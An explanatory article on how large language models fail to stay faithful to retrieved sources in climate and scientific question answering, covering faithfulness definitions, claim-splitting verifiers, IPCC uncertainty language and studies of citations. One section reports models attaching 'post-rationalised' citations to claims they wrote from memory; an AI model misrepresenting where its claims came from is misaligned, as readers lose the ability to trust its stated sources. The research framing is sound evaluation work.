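# Faithfulness and source-grounding failures of large language models in climate and scientific question answering

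## What it means for an answer to be faithful to its sources

A large language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to continue a piece of writing one word or part of a word at a time. Chatbots that run on these models answer questions about climate science, and their answers tend to be fluent and are often correct. In some of these chatbots, software looks up passages in scientific reports or policy documents, and the model writes its answer from them. This kind of answer is faithful if the passages support every claim in it and contradict none, where a claim is a short statement that makes sense by itself. Faithfulness matters because a reader who trusts the source documents will extend that trust to the whole answer, including any parts that came from somewhere else.

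Thulke, Kemmler and colleagues (2025), in *Listen to the Context*, asked ClimateGPT, a model specialised in climate science, about the purpose of the Global Stocktake, the five-yearly review of countries' collective progress towards the goals of the Paris Agreement. Along with the question, the model received three passages covering the purpose of the review, its influence on national climate plans and the stages of the two-year process. Its answer was fluent and sensible, but it put the start of the stocktake in 2023 and listed "economic implications, and societal impacts" among the things under review. None of the three passages gives a start date or mentions either of those topics.

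Whether the date is accurate is a separate question. The Paris Agreement set the first stocktake for 2023, according to the London School of Economics explainer *What is the Global Stocktake?* But according to the UN climate secretariat's page *The First Global Stocktake*, the process opened at the Glasgow climate conference in 2021 and closed at the Dubai conference in December 2023. A reader with only the three passages could not have learned that the review ended in 2023 but began earlier.

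Thulke and colleagues acknowledge that the unsupported year might make the answer more helpful to some readers. When they retrained the model to stay closer to its passages, it left the year out, but its answer was stiffer and included an unexplained reference to "paragraph 34 of 19/CMA.1".

### Answering from memory and answering from passages

Without a library of documents to consult, a language model has only its parameters, billions of numbers adjusted during training until the model predicts text well. To answer a question, it computes which word or word-piece is likely to come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. It tends to get facts right if they appeared often in the training text. But the parameters hold no reliable record of which document a fact came from, and the model produces correct dates and merely plausible ones by the same computation. If the user asks for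 references, the model can produce those in the same way, as text that resembles a reference.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) adds a search step before the model answers. In the main test by Thulke and colleagues, the search covered 756 documents, including climate assessment reports and research papers. A second, smaller model turned the question and the stored texts into lists of numbers, with similar lists for texts on similar subjects. Software then picked the five pages closest to the question and, within those pages, the five closest snippets of 115 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word). The answering model received these snippets along with the question. The general-purpose models in the comparison also received an instruction to use only information "fully grounded in the contexts".

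After that, the model generates text as usual. The snippets make some continuations more likely, but the model's training still influences what it writes and can conflict with the snippets, as *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (2026) points out. RAG gives the model sources to follow but doesn't guarantee that its answer will be faithful to them. In this test, the snippets supported only 30% of ClimateGPT's claims.

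### Fluent, true, faithful, traceable

An answer is faithful if the passages the model received support its claims. It is factual if its claims are true, whatever those passages contain, and fluent if it reads like the work of a competent writer. Source-grounding is broader than faithfulness and requires that a reader can trace each claim to a real source that supports it.

An invented example shows how an answer can have some of these properties but not others. Someone asks how long the first Global Stocktake took and when it ended. The software retrieves a single passage from a web page that contains an error. According to the page, the stocktake took two years and ended in 2022.

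| Answer | Fluent | True | Faithful | Source-grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It took two years and ended in 2022." (no source) | yes | no | yes | no |
| The same, with a link to the web page | yes | no | yes | yes |
| "It took two years and ended in December 2023." (no source) | yes | yes | no | no |
| The same, with a link to the UN climate secretariat's page | yes | yes | no | yes |
| "Two year it take." (link to the web page) | no | yes | yes | yes |
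| "It took four years and ended in 2025." (no source) | yes | no | no | no |

Thulke and colleagues argue that faithfulness matters even more than factuality in a RAG system. They reason that models may always get some rare facts wrong, but readers can at least check an answer if all its information has to come from the supplied passages. This is a good argument when the sources are well maintained, but a poor one when they include a faulty web page.

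A faithful answer is not necessarily useful. *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) points out that a model that refuses every question scores 100% on faithfulness, because a refusal contains no unsupported claims. In the paper's tests, ChatGPT-5-mini scored high on faithfulness when the prompt warned it not to make things up, but in the same conditions it failed to find the facts it was supposed to find.

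Papers define "faithfulness" differently, so two percentages reported under that name may measure different things. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) describes several overlapping classification schemes and concludes that the field has not yet settled on its categories. In *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026), "faithfulness" means accuracy on all questions for which the model had enough information, so a model can lose points just for failing to find the answer.

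### The definition, written out

Let *q* be the question, *K* = (*k*₁, …, *k*ₙ) the retrieved passages and *r* the response. Thulke and colleagues call *r* faithful to *K* if it contains nothing that contradicts *K* and nothing that is absent from *K*. To apply this, a checker splits *r* into claims and tests each one:

*r* is faithful to *K* if *K* ⊨ *c* for every claim *c* in *r*.

The symbol ⊨ stands for entailment. A passage entails a claim if a careful reader who takes the passage as true would also have to accept the claim. A passage that describes the stocktake as a two-year process entails that the stocktake lasts longer than a year and contradicts the claim that it lasts six months. The passage neither entails nor contradicts the claim that the stocktake began in 2023, so that claim is unsupported.

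Under the strict definition, a single unsupported claim makes the whole response unfaithful. Researchers therefore often report a less strict measure, the support rate, which is the share of claims that the passages support. A response with 20 claims, 15 of them supported, has a support rate of 75%. The strict definition does not depend on the question *q*, so a response can be faithful without answering the question.

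Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, write the test for factual error in similar notation, with a short reference answer in place of the passages. An answer fails their test if it makes a claim that the reference contradicts, or a specific claim, such as a date or a name, that is false. This test and the faithfulness test give the same result for a correct bare answer, a wrong answer, and a correct answer with a false detail added, but different results for a correct answer with a true detail added. If the reference is "2023", the answer "December 2023, in Dubai" is unfaithful to it but contains no factual error.

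Nobody has a list of all true statements, so researchers have to approximate factuality. Thulke and colleagues count a claim as factual if their library as a whole supports it. They treat the score as a lower bound because their search found no evidence for some true claims.

### Four failures, from the easiest to notice to the hardest

1. The answer cites a paper or a web address that does not exist. Anyone who looks it up will find out quickly. The failure was still common in 2025: leading models working without web search invented 10% to 25% of their references in a test by Huebscher, Mach and colleagues (2025), in *CLINB*.

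2. The reference is real but does not support the claim. The link opens and the title fits the subject, so a quick check passes. To notice the problem, the reader has to find the relevant part of the source and read it.

3. The answer adds a claim to what the passages contain, as ClimateGPT did with the year. The sentences around the addition have good support, which lends it credit. An expert may be worse placed to notice than a beginner, since an addition that is true will look familiar.

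4. The claim comes from the right passage but has lost its uncertainty or its scope. One finding in a 2021 climate assessment, which the newspaper Corrales Comment (2021) reprinted, is that average precipitation over land "has likely increased since 1950", and faster since the 1980s, with "medium confidence". Suppose an answer reads: "Precipitation has increased since 1950, and faster since the 1980s." Every word of it has a counterpart in the source. The restriction to land has gone, along with both expressions of doubt, and a reader who compares the two texts for matching content may well pass it.

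### What makes climate questions demanding

The precipitation finding comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. It has 195 member states (IPCC, 2026) and three working groups, which cover the physical science, impacts and adaptation, and cutting emissions. Volunteer experts assess the published research, and other experts and governments review their drafts. The 2021 physical-science report cited more than 14,000 papers, and government delegates then approved its short summary line by line (Carbon Brief, 2021). The qualifiers in that summary are therefore part of what the delegates approved.

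The most obvious difficulty is the length of the sources. The IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report, completed in March 2023, consists of seven reports with about 10,000 pages and 8 million words, according to a provisional count in *AR6 Quantification* (2025) by TIB, Germany's national library of science and technology. Five snippets of 115 tokens are a tiny sample of those reports. Some snippets that Thulke and colleagues print start or stop mid-sentence, so the text the model receives can easily omit a condition that limits a finding.

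The report is also ageing. In early December 2026 governments again postponed deciding when its successors will appear, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). An assistant that answers only from IPCC assessment reports will omit newer findings, but if it adds them from memory, its answer will be unfaithful to its source passages.

The IPCC's calibrated uncertainty language is a set of fixed terms for how sure a finding is. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the system. IPCC authors first judge the evidence (limited, medium or robust) and how far it agrees (low, medium or high). From these they can derive a level of confidence, on five steps from "very low" to "very high". Where they can put a probability on an outcome, they use a separate likelihood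 scale, which the IPCC kept for its sixth report. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "virtually certain" at least 99%. "About as likely as not" means 33% to 66%, "unlikely" at most 33%, "very unlikely" at most 10% and "exceptionally unlikely" at most 1%. The ranges overlap, so an outcome with a probability of 95% is both "likely" and "very likely".

In the IPCC guidance, Mastrandrea and colleagues warn against reading confidence as a probability, but Global Tipping Points' *Atlantic circulation* (2023) does so when it explains the IPCC's "medium confidence" as "about 5 on a scale of 1 to 10". Missing qualifiers are also informative. Authors may omit the confidence level when they give a likelihood and their confidence is high, and they may state a finding as fact when the evidence is overwhelming. An answer that drops "likely" therefore presents the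 finding in the form reserved for the best-established results.

Specialists do not always agree on what the IPCC's confidence and likelihood terms mean. Janzwood's *Confident, likely, or both?* recounts criticism that IPCC authors applied the terms inconsistently in the fifth report and that the distinctions between the scales remain unclear. Readers can therefore reasonably disagree about whether a paraphrase has kept the original meaning.

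Huebscher and colleagues took their questions from the logs of a public climate chatbot. The questions covered topics from weather extremes to climate finance, and climate scientists judged 29% of them to be matters of active debate. Few people can check answers across that whole range. Interest groups have also organised climate misinformation campaigns for decades, and if a page from one of these campaigns gets into the library, a perfectly faithful model will repeat its claims.

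### Human labels and agreement

Whether a passage supports a claim is ultimately a human judgement. A person reads both and records a verdict, called the human label. Researchers use these labels to test a verifier, a model or program that makes the same decision automatically.

Recall and specificity measure how well a verifier performs. Recall is the share of supported claims that it accepts, and specificity is the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. If people judge 80 of 100 claims supported and the other 20 unsupported, a verifier that accepts 60 of the supported claims has a recall of 75%. If it also rejects 18 of the unsupported claims, its specificity is 90%. It accepts 62 claims in total, so it reports a support rate of 62% when the true rate is 80%. A low score can therefore come from a strict verifier as well as from an unfaithful model.

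People disagree as well, and raw agreement flatters them when one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose two people label 100 claims and each marks 90 as supported. If they agree on 86 claims, that sounds impressive, but two people who handed out their labels at random in those proportions would agree on about 82. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With *p*ₒ as the observed agreement and *p*ₑ as the agreement expected by chance,

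κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

which here gives (0.86 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.22. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. When two people judged independently whether 300 short answers contained factual errors, Valjakka and colleagues measured a kappa of 0.81, which they consider strong.

Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to disagreement and equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of labellers and with missing labels, and it can count small disagreements on a graded scale as less serious than large ones. Both statistics measure only consistency, so two labellers who misread "medium confidence" in the same way will still be counted as agreeing.

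## How software checks an answer against its sources

Human labels are slow and expensive to collect. When Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, paid freelancers to check short biographies from chatbots, the average biography contained between 26 and 41 separate facts, depending on the chatbot, and cost about $4 to check. Researchers who want to compare several models on hundreds of questions therefore leave most of the checking to software, which usually works in three steps:

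1. Split the answer into claims.
2. Collect evidence for each claim.
3. Decide, claim by claim, whether the evidence supports it.

The score is the support rate:

support rate = number of supported claims / number of all claims

A language model usually does the first and third steps. Thulke and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o for both. They first gave it the question and the answer and asked for statements that make sense alone, without pronouns. Then they gave it the evidence and the list of claims, and asked for a short reason followed by a verdict on each claim, 1 if it follows directly from the evidence and 0 if not. The prompt includes worked examples about a student called John. "John is a dedicated student" gets a 1 because the text describes him often staying late in the library, so the verifier may make modest inferences. "John has a part-time job" gets a 0 because the text doesn't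 mention a job.

### One answer, checked by hand

The first three sentences of ClimateGPT's answer about the Global Stocktake make roughly six claims.

| Claim | What the three passages contain | Supported |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The Global Stocktake is part of the Paris Agreement. | A reference to Article 14 of the Agreement | yes |
| 2. It was due to begin in 2023. | No start date | no |
| 3. It assesses global progress on climate change. | "Collective progress" towards the Agreement's goals | yes |
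| 4. It considers scientific evidence. | The "best available science" | yes |
| 5. It considers economic implications and societal impacts. | Neither topic | no |
| 6. It informs updates to countries' climate commitments. | Countries are to use the outcome when they update their actions | yes |

Four of the six claims have support, so the support rate is 4/6, or 67%. But the rate for the same answer depends on how the splitter divides it into claims. The splitter could just as well divide claim 5 into two claims, one about economics and one about society, which would make the rate 4/7, or 57%. If it instead left claims 4 and 5 together, three of five claims would have support, and the rate would be 60%.

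### The same answer with different evidence

The table measures faithfulness, because the evidence consists of the passages that the model received. To measure factuality, Thulke and colleagues keep the first and third steps and change the second. For each claim, software searches their whole document library, and the verifier checks the claim against the results.

Suppose one document in the library describes how the stocktake deals with economic and social impacts. If the search finds it, claim 5 gains support and the score rises from 67% to 5/6, or 83%; otherwise the score stays at 67%, even though the claim is just as true. The factuality score is only a lower bound because the search can miss evidence and the library can lack it. The two scores can differ widely, as with ClimateGPT, whose passages supported 30% of its claims while the library supported 61%.

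The lower bound holds only if the verifier rarely accepts claims that it should reject. When Min and colleagues used ChatGPT as a verifier, most of its mistakes were of this kind, and they raised the estimated scores. The verdict on claim 2 may also depend on which document the search returns. A document that dates the first stocktake to 2023 seems to support the claim, but the UN climate secretariat's page dates the start of the process to 2021.

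A faithfulness check can also miss evidence. Some verifiers accept only short inputs, and cutting each passage off at a fixed length can remove the text that supports a citation. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) warn in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* that this makes the share of unsupported citations look several times higher. They instead slide a window along the full passage, so that support counts wherever it appears.

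### Ragas, FActScore and VeriScore

Thulke and colleagues adapted their prompts from Ragas, a toolkit that Es, James and colleagues introduced in *Ragas* (2023). Ragas uses the retrieved passages as evidence and needs no reference answer written by a person. Its faithfulness score ignores whether the answer addresses the question, so Es and colleagues measure relevance separately. A language model writes questions that the answer could be responding to, and software computes how similar these are to the real question. The weak point of Ragas is that it relies on a language model to decide both what counts as a claim and what counts as support, so replacing that model can change the scores of unchanged answers.

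FActScore measures factuality. Its unit is the "atomic fact", a short sentence with one piece of information. Min and colleagues chose such a small unit because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information, so a single verdict on a whole sentence would have hidden one or the other. For a response *y* with a list of atomic facts *A* and a knowledge source *C*, the score is

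f(*y*) = (1/|*A*|) × Σ 1[*C* supports *a*], summed over every fact *a* in *A*,

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A model's FActScore is the average of f(*y*) over the prompts it answers, so refusals do not count against it.

The formula assumes that nobody would dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. Min and colleagues tested it on biographies, with Wikipedia as the source, because this pairing meets the assumptions reasonably well. They also warn against using it for nuanced or debatable facts. Climate questions fit the assumptions poorly because scientists actively debate many of them. A wrong year for a conference would also lower the score as much as a wrong estimate of sea-level rise, and a library of reports from different decades will contain conflicting figures.

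*VeriScore* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) addresses a different problem, which is that much of a long answer cannot be checked. An earlier method, SAFE, produced claims such as "3.2 is a number". It also split one remark about Longwood House, a Napoleonic museum, into four overlapping claims, starting with "Longwood House is a place", so the remark counted four times. VeriScore extracts only claims about events and states, with the details of time and place they need, and ignores advice and opinion. The model that splits the answer into claims is also given up to three sentences before the current one and one after it, which helps it replace pronouns with names. Software then searches Google for each claim, and the verifier checks the claim against up to ten results.

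VeriScore has trouble with claims that connect several facts. Song and colleagues give the example that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for later impeachments. Search results may confirm each fact but contain nothing about the connection. Climate answers often make claims of this type, such as that warming made a particular flood more likely. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses VeriScore as its main measure, with GPT-5 as the underlying model.

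### How splitting changes meaning

The IPCC found that average precipitation over land has likely increased since 1950. A splitter designed to produce the smallest possible pieces may reduce this to "precipitation has increased", which is a broader and more confident claim. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example of a population figure for France that applies to 2026 and excludes the overseas departments. If the figure is separated from those details, a verifier may compare it with a figure for another year or territory.

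Keeping the conditions attached also has a drawback, because one wrong condition makes the whole claim fail. In TriQua, Liu and colleagues list a core statement and its conditions separately and count each as one unit. If the population figure and the exclusion are right but the year is wrong, the sentence scores 2/3 instead of 0.

Expressions of uncertainty are especially easy to lose when an answer is split into claims. *EvoTrustRAG* (2026) prompts the model doing the splitting to keep dates, quantities and negation but leave out hedges, unless the hedges themselves assert a fact. A model following this instruction could easily drop "likely" from a climate claim. An answer that kept the IPCC's "likely" would then get the same score as one that left it out, because both would be reduced to the same claim.

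Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, applied several methods of splitting text into claims to the same biographies and got different FActScores. One method produced an average of 20 claims per biography that the original text supported, and another produced 42. A splitter can also hide errors by leaving out claims. In their example, a sentence calls Charles Babbage a French mathematician, philosopher and food critic. If the splitter returns only "Charles Babbage was a mathematician", the errors are never checked and the sentence gets a perfect score.

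When *DnDScore* (2024) rewrote split claims to include the missing context, 19% of the verdicts changed, mostly from unsupported to supported. Outright mistakes in splitting seem to be less common. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two people checked 410 split claims and found one that misstated the original and 13 that made no sense alone. A similar check in *VetScore* (2026), which deals with veterinary answers, found problems in 11 of 120 text segments, including five slight shifts in meaning, and correcting them barely changed the average score. How finely a method splits text and how much context it keeps probably affect the results more than these mistakes do.

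Checking a claim without splitting it can also cause errors. In the error analysis of *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), the verifier tended to accept complex claims based on evidence for only one part. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) reports that splitting improves results when each piece has its own matching evidence, but can make them worse when the evidence is coarse and the verdicts on the pieces are unreliable. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) tests a compromise in which the verifier checks each piece again with the full claim in view.

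### Contradicted or merely missing

Most of these methods give a claim the same verdict whether the passages contradict it or just don't mention it. In the example about John, the text says he studies computer science, which contradicts "John is majoring in Biology". That claim gets the same 0 as the claim about a part-time job, which the text doesn't mention.

Song and colleagues merged the contradicted and inconclusive categories because they had too few contradicted claims to test a verifier on. When people compared 320 claims with search results, they judged 176 supported, nine contradicted and the rest inconclusive. Min and colleagues found contradictions more often. They examined 30 unsupported facts from Perplexity, a chatbot with web search, and found that 13 were each contradicted by a single sentence in Wikipedia. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different texts,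 but the type of evidence probably matters too, because a full encyclopedia article has more chances to contradict a claim than ten short search results.

The merger hides whether an answer added a detail or got one wrong, which readers would want to know. An answer that adds a start date for the stocktake loses credit for one claim, and so does an answer that gets the stocktake's length wrong.

Entailment classifiers can distinguish the two cases. These models are trained on many pairs of texts to decide whether the first entails the second, and some also recognise contradiction. A widely used one, described in *Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation* (2024), has 11 billion parameters and was trained on six collections of labelled pairs. It answers only yes or no, and researchers use the probability of "yes" as a score. *TRUE* (2022) compared automatic checkers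 on 11 datasets and recommended large entailment models as one of two good starting points. However, *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) tried an off-the-shelf classifier to test whether claims extracted from sentences followed from them, found serious limitations, and switched to a prompted GPT-4o.

*Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents AttrScore, which checks an answer against the reference it cites and assigns one of three labels. An answer is "attributable" if the reference fully supports it, "contradictory" if the two conflict, and "extrapolatory" if the reference does not contain enough information. In one contradictory example, the answer gives Germany's 2020 unemployment rate as 4.31%, but the cited page gives 3.81%.

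Yue and colleagues tried both prompting large models and training smaller ones. They created many of the errors in the training data artificially. For a question about which apostle had a thorn in his side, they changed the answer from Paul to Phillip to create a contradiction, and swapped the source for an article on the letter "thorn" to create a source with too little information. They acknowledge that real errors may be subtler. Contradictions were the hardest category for most models on answers collected from a real search engine, and even GPT-4 often classified them as supported. Nearly a third of GPT-4's mistakes came from overlooking details such as numbers and dates. In one case it accepted a salary of $131,930 because the source's $132,147 was "very close". Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes, but climate answers contain many figures that differ only slightly.

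Goo and colleagues ran five checkers on the same citations. A small version of AttrScore was the most lenient. An entailment classifier was the strictest, and Ragas was nearly as strict.

### Marking the unsupported words

*LettuceDetect* (Kovács and Recski, 2025) skips the splitting step. It uses a small model that reads the passages, the question and the answer together and gives each token of the answer a probability of being unsupported. Neighbouring tokens with probabilities above 0.5 are marked as a single span. The model was trained on RAGTruth, a collection of 18,000 chatbot responses in which people had marked the unsupported parts. In one response, annotators marked the words "highest 75%" because, according to the source, the third quartile splits off the lowest 75% of the data.

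The model checks 30 to 60 answers per second on one graphics processor and marks the unsupported words. Kovács and Recski report much lower accuracy for finding the exact words than for detecting that an answer contains an error. They also limited the input to 4,096 tokens, which is enough for a few snippets but not for a chapter of an IPCC report. Later versions cover seven languages, according to *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026), which adds Danish and Icelandic. RAGTruth contains answers to web questions, business reviews and news summaries, so the model has had little training on scientific reports. The model can also mark only words that are present, so if an answer omits "likely", it can flag the error only by marking the surrounding sentence.

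### Why long answers fail more often

Thulke and colleagues counted an answer as unfaithful if LettuceDetect marked even one span in it. Their retrained ClimateGPT had a support rate of 57% under the Ragas method, but only 34% of its answers passed this test. The verifier in *EvoTrustRAG* distinguishes claims that the sources contradict from claims that the sources have too little information to judge, but it also fails an answer that contains a single claim of either kind.

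Under such a rule, an answer with more claims is less likely to pass. If each claim independently had a 95% chance of being supported, an answer with *n* claims would pass with probability 0.95ⁿ, which is 77% for five claims and 36% for 20. ClimateGPT's answers averaged about 21 claims.

The support rate does not have this built-in penalty, because extra claims of the same quality do not change the average. In practice, later claims tend to be worse. Min and colleagues found that facts near the end of a biography were less accurate than those near the start. They suggest that models mention common knowledge first and that early errors lead to later ones.

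A model can also raise its support rate by writing less. VeriScore counters this with a second quantity, the share of an expected number of claims, *K*, that the answer delivers with support. If *S* claims out of *n* are supported, then

*P* = *S*/*n*, *R* = min(*S*/*K*, 1), F₁@*K* = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*).

With *K* = 10, an answer with two claims, both supported, has *P* = 1 and *R* = 0.2, for a score of 0.33. An answer with 20 claims, 15 of them supported, has *P* = 0.75 and *R* = 1, for a score of 0.86. The choice of *K* is somewhat arbitrary. Song and colleagues use the median number of claims in all the models' responses to a type of question, while *Only Say What You Know* uses the median number of supported claims. Adding a model that makes many claims can therefore change every model's score.

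### Matching quotations

If a model has to quote its source, software can check the quotation without judging its meaning. *ResearchQA* (Imran and Solanky, 2026) is a test of this kind, with 6,211 questions about 494 open-access scientific papers. For each claim, the model must quote a passage from the paper word for word, and a program searches the paper's text for it.

A plain comparison rejects many genuine quotations, because software that extracts text from a PDF often damages it. Words keep the hyphens from line breaks or gain spaces in the middle, and pairs of letters such as "fi" may turn into a single character. Imran and Solanky clean up the quotation and the paper in the same way before comparing them. If there is still no match, the program removes all the spaces and tries again.

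They considered a similarity score instead, like those RAG software uses to find passages. Such a score tolerates damaged text, but it would also pass an invented sentence on the right topic. If a paper says that rainfall "has likely increased" and the model quotes it as "has very likely increased", the two score as almost identical, whereas an exact match would fail. Counting shared words is no better. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims with human labels, Goo and colleagues found that claims shared nearly as many words with passages that refuted them as with those that supported them.

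Eight models answered the same 100 questions from ResearchQA, and 70% to 85% of each model's quotations matched. A language model graded the same answers for factual accuracy, and every model averaged at least 4.7 out of 5. Imran and Solanky also had it grade how well the answers were grounded in the paper, without giving it the paper, but dropped that score because every model got a perfect 5.

Some of the unmatched quotations are probably faithful paraphrases, or real quotations from text too damaged to repair. The test also leaves out papers whose text could not be extracted, so old scanned reports would probably cause more false alarms. A match proves only that the words are in the paper, not that they support the claim. A model could follow a claim about the economic side of the Global Stocktake with an exact quotation about "the best available science", and the program would accept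 it.

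## Why models write claims their sources do not contain

Even when a cited source supports a claim, the model may have produced the claim from memory and attached a passage that seemed to fit. Researchers have tested this explanation and two others. One is that a passage conflicts with what the model learned in training, and the other is that training for approved behaviour leads a model to alter texts it should report.

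### Citations attached after the answer

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also helped cause the model to write it. The faithfulness of an *answer* is different, because it depends only on what the answer and the passages contain. In their example, a model answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a document containing that fact. If the model would have written "Berlin" from memory anyway, the citation is correct but "post-rationalised". The text looks the same whether or not the model used the document. The model may also cite a document about Berlin's nightlife just because it contains the word "Berlin", in which case the citation is also incorrect.

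A correct citation does little harm to a reader who only wants to check the claim, even if the model did not use the cited source to write it. But a model that adds citations this way can just as easily attach one to a claim that no passage supports.

A claim's origin can't be seen in the text, so Wallat and colleagues tested for post-rationalisation indirectly. They reasoned that if a citation reflects where a claim came from, adding irrelevant words to another document should not change the citation. They gave real users' questions, each with five Wikipedia passages, to Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model specially trained to answer with citations. They then took a short cited phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of another document and asked the question again.

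When the altered document was chosen at random, 12% of the new answers that repeated the phrase cited that document for it. The share was 57% when the model had rated the document relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and also measured how often the model cites the same document without the planted phrase, a comparison the original test lacked. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, although the article was still among its passages.

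For relevant but uncited passages, the planted words moved 14.0% and 14.8% of citations on two sets of Wikipedia-based questions, 9.1% on a third, and 2.9% on questions with passages from the wider web. Comparing results with and without the planted words mattered most for passages the model already cited for something else. Counting any citation of the altered passage, the rate was 79% to 90%. Without the planted words it was 100%, because the researchers had chosen passages that the model already cited. Counting only citations for the claim in question, the rate with the planted words was 11% to 20%.

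These rates are well below those for Command R+, but the two studies differ in model, phrases and scoring, so the gap cannot be attributed to any one of these differences. Khan and Bhuyan also concede that, once the words are in the passage, a model that cites it may simply be following the instruction to answer from the passages. They did not check by hand how often this applies.

They also tested three search agents trained from the same Qwen model with rewards for correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and the study was large enough to detect a change of about seven percentage points. This is not very surprising, because the rewards never depended on the citations.

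### How one model decides to cite

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside a model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for the parts that decide whether to add a citation. A model of this kind processes text in a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between words, and a further block that transforms the information at each word. Activation patching shows which of these parts matter:

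1. Run the model on a question with a relevant document, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and record the numbers that each part computes.
2. Run it on the same question with an irrelevant document of the same length and structure.
3. Copy the numbers of one part from one run into the other, and see whether the model becomes more or less inclined to cite.

The measure is the model's preference, right after the answer, for an opening bracket (the start of a citation) over a full stop. If *D* is the difference between the scores of these two symbols, the effect of a patch is

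(*D* patched − *D* irrelevant) / (*D* relevant − *D* irrelevant).

Suppose *D* is 4 with the relevant document and −2 with the irrelevant one. A patch that raises *D* from −2 to 1 scores 3/6, so the patched part restores half of the preference for citing.

Many parts of the model contributed to the citing behaviour, which was easier to break than to restore. Disrupting a single attention head in layer 15 removed more than 60% of the behaviour, while restoring a single head typically brought back only 10% to 30%. Patching the model's activations at the word "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or break the citation, even though the question was identical in both runs. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the model relies heavily on a shallow cue, namely whether a name in the question also appears in the document.

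Van Dort and Heuss had expected the model's internal representation of the answer, "Kampala", to be central to the decision to cite, but other parts of the model mattered more. When they amplified the parts that favour citing by 20%, more than 90% of missing citations appeared, with almost no effect on whether the answers were correct. This suggests that the model can cite a document without having used it. It doesn't prove that citing and answering are separate processes, because they did not trace how the model produces the answer. They also tested only one small model, with one document at a time, and a name match is a better guide there than in a library where hundreds of documents mention the Paris Agreement.

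### Passages that contradict the model's memory

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) measured how often models answer from memory when the passages contradict it. They replaced a value, usually a date, with a false one throughout the passages and asked the question again. A model that still gave the original value had answered from memory. Across six open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims came from memory. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the rate rose from 1.2% for the smallest model to 13.3% for the largest. An earlier version of the test gave rates about twice as high because the original value was often still visible in a passage's title or in the question.

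The rate also depends on how far the false date is from the true one. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate was 4.6% when the date moved by two to five years and 16.3% when it moved by more than a century. The smaller shift is probably closer to what happens when a new report revises an old figure.

Even a model that can produce the correct answer on its own usually follows the passage. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original value without any passages in 220 cases, but in 191 of these it still gave the false value from the passage. In about a quarter of cases, the largest Qwen model more usefully gave both the passage's value and the one from its memory, and flagged that the source seemed wrong.

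In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory carried a citation, about the same as for claims from the passages. Entailment classifiers did no better than chance at telling the two groups apart. Abbas and colleagues suggest that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. That cannot fully explain the result, because they had removed the original value from every passage. The classifiers failed to detect a wrong number in the text they were given, much as GPT-4 did in the tests by Yue and colleagues. The explanation fits ordinary use better, where passage and memory often agree and a support check cannot show which one the model used.

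Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, found a much weaker effect. They gave nine open models, with 1.7 to 122 billion parameters, short structured facts about Czech and Slovak subjects and asked for sentences in one of four languages. Each of the 912 inputs had a true version, a counterfactual version with names or dates swapped, and a fictional version. An LLM judge, Kimi K3, rated how faithful the sentences were to the input on a scale from 1 to 5. Sentences based on counterfactual inputs scored only 0.05 points lower on average than those based on true ones.

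Another judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, measured a difference of 0.18, but it agreed less well with human labels. Kimi scored a hand-labelled sample more generously than the human labellers did, by 0.35 points for true inputs and 0.16 for counterfactual ones. This bias is larger than the effect Kimi was supposed to measure, so the effect may not exist.

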